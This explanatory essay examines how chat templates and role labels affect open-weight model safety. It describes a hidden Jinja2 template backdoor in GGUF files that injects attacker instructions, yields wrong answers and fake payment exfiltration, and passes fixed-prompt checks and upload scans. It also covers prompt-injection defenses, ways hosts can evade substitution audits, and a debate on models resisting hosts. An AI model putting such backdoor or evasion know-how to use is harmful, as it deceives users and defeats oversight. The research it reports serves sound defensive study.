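The models trained in plain text may have stayed safer partly because they learned less. Gemma's score for following instructions rose from 22.4 to only 23.6 with plain text, compared with 30.2 with the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation, but mainly based on one comparison between two Llama models. The math results are better evidence for a planned mismatch because those models kept most of what they had learned.

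The distillation study also tested using the chat template for only one of the two models. Gemma gave harmful replies to 18.3% of requests when only the small model used the template, 16.9% when only the large one did, and 51.4% when both did. The study concludes that the small model's format matters most, but these results suggest that using the template for both matters more.

In all these cases the host chose the template, or could have. In the next kind of mismatch, someone else has chosen the template for the host.

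### A program inside the model file

Model developers usually publish weights at full precision, and these weights need a lot of memory. Volunteers and companies convert them to lower precision so that the models run on ordinary computers, then upload the results. Most of these conversions use GGUF, a format that puts the weights, the tokenizer's settings and the chat template in a single file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's public hub held over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026.

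The template in such a file is a program written in Jinja2, a language with loops and conditions. The template needs these to go through the messages and to handle tools, images and reasoning. The host's software runs the program for every request. But a condition can also test what the user has written, and the program can put any text into the prompt.

This makes a backdoor possible, meaning a hidden behavior that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. In the version that Fogel and colleagues tested, the altered template looks for a chosen phrase in the user's latest message. If it finds the phrase, it adds a secret instruction at the top of the prompt as a system message, above the host's own. If T is the original template, T′ the altered one and m a conversation without the trigger, then

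T′(m) = T(m)

When the trigger phrase is absent, both templates produce exactly the same prompt, so a test can't tell them apart unless it includes the phrase. This also applies to provider checks that use a fixed set of prompts, like Moonshot's.

The attacker doesn't need to touch the weights or have access to the host's computer. Uploading a file that someone will download is enough.

When a template has been tampered with, the host may be the one deceived. It still decides which tokens the model receives, but through a program it probably hasn't read. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. A log of the user's messages would look normal, and the hidden instruction would appear only in a record of the finished prompt from a conversation that contained the trigger. Even there, extra text isn't always suspicious, because legitimate templates can add it too,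 as Qwen2.5's does with a system message naming the model and its maker.

Training a model to prioritize system messages over user messages makes a tampered template more harmful, because the instruction hidden in the template appears in a genuine system message. Encoding untrusted text separately doesn't help, because the template is treated as trusted.

### With and without the trigger

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to give wrong but plausible answers, and the trigger was an ordinary request for precision. Each model answered 500 factual questions under both the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger.

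| Model | Accuracy, original template | Accuracy, altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Average, 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The trigger phrase or the altered template on its own changed accuracy by only 1.7 points on average and 6 points at most. The wrong answers were hard to spot because they were as fluent as the right ones and usually differed from them in one detail, such as a date a few years off.

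Larger models in the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families followed the hidden instruction more reliably than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that models become easier to exploit in this way as they get better at following instructions, but admit they haven't shown the cause. Qwen3 4B doesn't fit the trend as well, because it still answered two thirds of the questions correctly.

In the second experiment, the instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. On average, the models included a visible link in about 90% of replies, a link hidden in the page's code in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80%, which is true only of the visible and hidden links. No model included the link without the trigger.

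The researchers repeated both experiments with three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, which are programs for running models. The results were similar because all four run the template from the file. Software that builds the prompt without that template, as vLLM does for gpt-oss, should be unaffected, but the comparison didn't include gpt-oss.

### Agents

An agent with an altered template can act for the attacker as well as give wrong answers. On AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks described earlier, gpt-oss-20b carried out the attacker's goal in 68.9% of cases with the trigger, the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model in 60.9% and Qwen3 8B in 19.2%. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

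The attack's lower success rate on Qwen3 doesn't seem to come from the model recognising it. In about 46% of failed attacks, Qwen3's reasoning dealt only with the user's task and never mentioned the hidden instruction. In another 28%, the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Whenever the attack succeeded, the reasoning mentioned the instruction, so a host that reads its model's reasoning might notice something wrong.

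Defenses against prompt injection made little difference, because most mark or filter the content an agent fetches. On a second benchmark, the attack succeeded against Mistral in 83% of cases without a defense and in 79% to 82% with two of the three defenses. The third lowered the rate to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its normal tasks.

The researchers also tested two complete products in a small number of trials. A browser agent using an altered Qwen3 14B sent fake payment details to the researchers' server in all four purchases, then completed each order normally. A programming agent added the researchers' script to the web pages it was building. Nothing unusual happened in the comparison trials without the trigger, three with the browser agent and five with the programming agent.

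### What the scans look for

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face and later removed them. The platform scans uploads for known malware, data that could run code when loaded, and other unsafe content in model files. The researchers document only one scan result, for a small Phi-4 model, and that scan finished without a warning.

The scanners were working correctly, but they look for code that could attack the computer, and this template only writes text. An earlier flaw in one library let a template run arbitrary code on the host's machine, and the library's maintainers fixed it in 2024 by limiting what templates can do. This backdoor gets past that limit because it uses only the ordinary conditions that every template needs.

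The researchers reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided that the problem wasn't a vulnerability in its system, though the company might consider it in future versions. LM Studio, which makes software for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Many of those users probably don't know that the model file contains a program.

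A host that knows to look for tampering can protect itself fairly easily. It can extract the template from the file and compare it line by line with the one the model developer published, using a tool the researchers released. But many people alter templates for good reasons, such as adding a company's instructions, and the comparison flags those changes too. A scanner could instead look for code that both tests the user's words and adds a new system instruction, which is an unusual combination. The researchers say this would have caught both of the altered files they examined, but an attacker who expects such a scan can disguise the code.

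The 180,000 repositories contained only 3,130 distinct templates, about one for every 57 repositories, which may make the problem more manageable than it sounds. A platform could plausibly have people review the common templates and warn about the rest, although nobody seems to have tried this.

### Safety instructions in the template

The same position in the prompt can also hold instructions that protect the model. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove role markers from the user's text and label it as untrusted. They tried them on seven models with 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless questions each. These are the shares of jailbreak prompts that the models refused:

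| Model | Neither | Safety system message | Safety template | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 29% | 39% | 29% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 47% | 53% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 73% | 70% | 63% |
| Phi 3.1 mini | 63% | 71% | 73% | 79% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84% | 87% | 93% | 92% |

The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 12.5% from using the template and system message together. In its table, the template alone adds about 8 points and the system message alone about 6. The template made no difference for Mistral, and Llama refused less with both than with either one alone. With only 100 prompts per model, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

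The models refused almost none of the harmless questions, but these were simple factual questions that gave no reason for refusal. The test therefore doesn't show whether the template makes a model refuse reasonable requests that merely look risky. Removing role markers also damages legitimate text that contains them.

One practical advantage of a template over a system message is that it comes with the model file, so an application builder who forgets to write safety instructions still gets the ones in the template. Those instructions protect against users only if the host leaves the template in place, and a host can delete them as easily as someone else could add a backdoor.

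Fogel and colleagues argue for controlling who writes templates instead of restricting what templates can do. Tools, images and reasoning modes all depend on conditions and loops in the template, so banning these would break normal use. In other software, a signed record can link a program to its source and builder, but GGUF files have no such record. A signature from the model developer alone wouldn't be enough because someone else usually makes the converted file. That person would have to sign it too, or the host could take the template from the developer's repository and ignore the one in the file.

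## What does a trained role order still protect when the host writes every token?

A role order determines whose instructions the model follows when parties disagree, so what it protects depends on which parties are in conflict and which of them writes the role labels. When the host runs the weights itself, it writes all the labels. The order then helps protect the host against a malicious web page, but it doesn't let the model developer control the host, and it can work against the user.

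### The host and third-party content

In the earlier hotel example, a review contains an instruction for the agent. The host's software fetched the page, so it can truthfully label the review as a tool result, and the host has no reason to help the reviewer by mislabeling it. A model trained on a role hierarchy is then more likely to put the user's request first. The order works here because it protects the host, which also writes the labels.

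This fails if the host's software encodes marker characters in the review as reserved tokens, because the reviewer can then write role labels too. The model may also follow instructions in a correctly labelled review, as many open models do. Role embeddings are meant to help by attaching the role to every token, not just to the boundaries between messages.

In the method that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, the network adds a learned vector for the role to each token's own vector:

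eₜ = E_token[xₜ] + E_role[hₜ]

Here xₜ is the token and hₜ is its role: system, user, data or output. The same word therefore has a different vector in a web page than in a system message. With vectors of 2,880 numbers, as in gpt-oss, four roles would add only 11,520 numbers. Wu and colleagues argue that markers are too few to keep their effect over a long text, such as a novel to be summarized. Their method raised average robustness by up to 18.68% across several kinds of attack.

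In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) instead rotate the vectors of data tokens. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The rotation adds no learned parameters. They fine-tuned six base models on ordinary instructions and compared them with versions that had only markers and a prompt identifying which parts were data. Rotation lowered the average success rate of injected instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

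In the same comparison, Wu and colleagues' method did little better than the markers and prompt. They reported larger gains themselves, but those were the best results from several training sets, some of which included attacks, so the findings may not conflict.

Both methods require a role for each token. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), which builds on the added vectors, describes the roles as a second input sequence alongside the tokens. Zverev and colleagues assume that the system's design determines the roles, for instance by always treating external files as data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* instead takes the roles from the delimiter tokens in the sequence, so a forged delimiter could give every token after it a false role.

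*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that real separation needs a tag that the untrusted party cannot write. Position is not enough, because it encodes where a token is, not who wrote it. The paper counts ASIDE as an early example of such a tag.

Web pages and users can't change the tag, but the host still sets it. Zverev and colleagues also tested false tags by giving injected text the vectors for instructions instead of data. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often. A host running such a model could make the same change to any text.

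### The model developer and the host

A model's probabilities depend only on its weights and its input. Suppose s is a prompt from OpenAI's servers with a system message OpenAI wrote, and s′ is a prompt that someone composed at home. If the two contain the same tokens, then

P(y | s) = P(y | s′), for every reply y

No training can make the model follow a system message from OpenAI but reject an identical copy written by the host. The tendency to follow system messages is in the weights, and *When Context Gets Root* notes that it persists without the software that normally assigns the roles.

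A rule meant to bind the host therefore has to be trained into the model's weights as behavior that doesn't depend on role labels. A model might, for example, refuse to help with chemical weapons whichever role the request comes from. But the model developer can then no longer make exceptions. Through an API, a company could use a system message to let its model answer questions from a vetted laboratory that it would refuse from others. With open weights, any host could write the same message, so the model has to either refuse the laboratory too or answer everyone.

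The model can't solve this by asking who is writing. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), every system rejected a user's bare claim to be its developer. But if the user then asks the model to check the claim by questioning them, the model can come to accept it as proven, even though the user has shown only that they know how such systems work. The paper warns application builders never to grant permissions based on such a judgement.

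Some protections in gpt-oss don't depend on role labels. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Changing a label can't supply knowledge the model never learned, though a host could add it through documents or further training. Refusals are also trained into the weights, but the right prefill gets past most of them.

OpenAI's case for releasing the model did not depend on the role order or the refusals. To simulate an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a large computing budget, the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests and to improve at biology and hacking, then measured the result. Its internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach the High danger level in OpenAI's risk framework.

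Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them. The company still ran the test and judged the result itself, and the conclusion applies to one model from August 2025. A well-trained role order would not justify releasing a stronger open model that failed such a test.

According to the model card, further protection is up to the companies and application builders that deploy the models. OpenAI chose not to train the models' reasoning to avoid bad thoughts, partly so that deployers could monitor it for signs of misbehavior. The host decides whether anyone does this monitoring.

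### Who holds the key?

A possible defense against false labels is a digital signature, which is a number computed from a text and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed.

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) applies this to agents, which often write new prompts based on earlier ones. Each prompt is a bundle:

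P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

Here σ is the signature, the parent is the prompt the agent derived this one from, and the policy defines what the prompt may do. A derived prompt can lose permissions but never gain them. If the user's request lets the hotel agent search and book, a prompt derived from a malicious review can't add permission to send email. According to the paper, these properties hold mathematically, which is true as long as the software enforces them.

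In *Prompt Fencing* (2025), a gateway in front of the model, rather than the model itself, checks every signed segment and rejects prompts with missing or invalid signatures. The paper considers models unsuited to this job because they process tokens probabilistically. In its prototype, only a written explanation tells the model what the boundaries between segments mean, so the model still has to interpret labels in text. *A2AS* (2025) attaches integrity hashes, short fingerprints of a prompt's content and origin, and lets the application's engineers decide what happens when one doesn't match.

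*CONTINUITY* (2026) points out that a valid signature shows which component produced an action, but not that the component was authorized to take it or that the permission is still current.

These systems can help a company protect its own agents from tampered documents. But the gateway is part of the host's software, so a host that doesn't want the check can remove the gateway and send the model exactly the tokens that a verified prompt would have produced. This is true even if OpenAI holds the private key, because the host's software would still do the checking and pass the result to the model as tokens.

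None of these systems attempts a check inside the network, which would be harder to evade. If the weights could verify a signature, a host without the private key couldn't forge a permission. The host could still train the check away, or reuse a genuine signed message in another conversation unless the signature covered the whole conversation.

### The user and the host

The user of a hosted service sees their own messages and the replies, but not the full text the model reads. A host could add a system message telling a shopping assistant to favor one brand, and the role order would make the model more likely to follow that message even when the user asks for impartial advice. Much hidden text is harmless, such as a help desk's instructions, but the user can't tell whether it is.

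Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied hosts that secretly replace a model with a cheaper one. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. When a system message told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, they generally went along with it, though some occasionally contradicted it. The other checks have weaknesses too:

| What the user checks | What it can reveal | How a host can evade it |
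|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | A much weaker model | Send known test questions to the real model |
| The distribution of many replies | A change in behavior on the tested prompts | Use the substitute for only some requests |
| The probabilities of individual tokens | Small changes to the weights | Not provide the probabilities |
| A statement signed by the hardware | Which software and weights ran | Not offer the statement |

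Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the usual statistical test of replies. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For any two replies, k counts the positions at which they have the same token. With P for the trusted copy and Q for the service, the distance between them is

D = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

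Suppose every reply is one word, and the trusted copy returns "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. If the service always returns "yes", D is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.5. If the service also returns each word half the time, D is 0. Real samples vary by chance, so the auditor also estimates how large D would get if both sets of replies came from the same model.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77.4% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues spent less than a dollar per audit to test 31 services offering Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published.

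A failed test doesn't show what the host changed. The test should detect a hidden system message that affects replies to the test prompts, but it also detects lower precision and different sampling settings. Cai and colleagues also found that commercial services never exactly matched local copies of the models, even when both always picked the most probable token, so some differences are innocent.

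Passing the test proves even less. The distance D compares replies one position at a time, so it can't distinguish a model that randomly outputs "yes yes" or "no no" from one that randomly outputs "yes no" or "no yes". A tampered template with a hidden trigger would probably pass too. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the test did no better than chance when only 20% of the replies came from a compressed model.

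Later tests improve on this but don't solve the problem. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports higher detection rates than earlier methods, including when the host mixes models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed from the official versions. But the paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) gives a similar warning about audits based only on output, and adds that many alternatives need internal access or an honest host.

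### What attestation can prove

Attested inference runs the model in a protected area of the processor that the host can't secretly alter. The hardware signs a statement with its own key, listing fingerprints of the software and weights it loaded, and the user compares these with published values. Because the hardware holds the key and the user does the checking, it is harder for the host to fake the result than to remove a gateway.

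The slowdown from protection seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 processor with and without protection. Protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 2.88% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.38% with a single request, but a commercial host rarely serves one request at a time.

The arrangement also requires suitable hardware, open-source serving software and a trusted way to publish the fingerprints, and the user has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Most importantly, the host has to agree to it, and nobody can make a person running gpt-oss at home do so in a protected area.

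Attesting the weights doesn't show what text the model received. If the protected program accepts any system message from the host, the user learns that the real gpt-oss ran, but not what instructions it had. To establish the instructions too, the program would need to fix the template and system message, or show the user the complete token sequence. Cai and colleagues studied model substitution and did not test this. Even with the full sequence, the user would still have to judge whether the reply was good.

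### Is token control redundant if the host can edit the weights?

One could object that this matters little, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals directly. With the same number of attempts, editing the weights produced harmful replies more often than prefilling did. OpenAI also assumed that attackers would fine-tune gpt-oss, which suggests that the order of roles is irrelevant to serious misuse.

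The objection is mostly right about determined attackers. Editing weights takes more skill than writing a prefill, but most attackers can download a model that someone else has edited. The expensive attack that OpenAI simulated aimed to add dangerous abilities, and removing refusals takes far fewer resources. Anyone deciding whether to release a model should therefore assume that others will publish edited versions.

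Some people control the tokens without having the weights. If a hosting company lets customers send raw prompts, those customers can forge role labels and prefill replies, but they can't edit the model. A model that recovers from bad prefilled openings gives the company some protection that it would otherwise have to build itself.

Changing the tokens is also easier to reverse and hide than editing the weights. A host can change the system message for one user and serve everyone else normally with the same unaltered weights. Edited weights affect every request unless the host runs a second copy, and a statistical test has a fair chance of detecting the edits. Token control is therefore the greater concern for a user worried about being singled out.

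A host can also weaken refusals by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can do this, but the host then knows that it has changed the model. The host may never notice that its software has left out a marker or a safety message. Refusals that survive such mistakes are worth having even if an attacker could quickly remove them.

### Should a model resist its host?

The case for resisting the host is that other people are affected too. Users may never see the model's instructions, and a harmful answer can hurt people outside the conversation. Since the model can't verify who wrote the system message, it seems reasonable for it to treat a claim of authority as weak evidence when a mistake would do severe harm. On this view, the model should refuse a few kinds of request whatever role label they carry and however the host has started its reply, even if that sometimes frustrates an honest host.

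The argument for host control is that it is much of the reason to release weights. OpenAI calls the freedom to modify a model "one of the most useful properties of open models". A host may need to change the format for a new use, keep private data on its own machines, or prefill misbehavior to study it. If someone runs a model alone at home, there may be no other user to protect, and a model that overrides that person's instructions leaves a distant company in control of their computer. A host that sets its own guardrails in the system slot is also using the role order as OpenAI intended.

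Supporters of host control could accept a short list of refusals for catastrophic harm, and supporters of resistance have little reason to want a model to reject an opening brace or an unusual date. Cases are harder when the host's instructions disadvantage a user without doing anything catastrophic, like the shopping assistant that secretly favors a brand. A model could refuse to deceive users whatever its system message says, but it can't tell whether there is a user separate from the host. The same tokens might come from a company misleading a customer or from a novelist writing both sides of the conversation.
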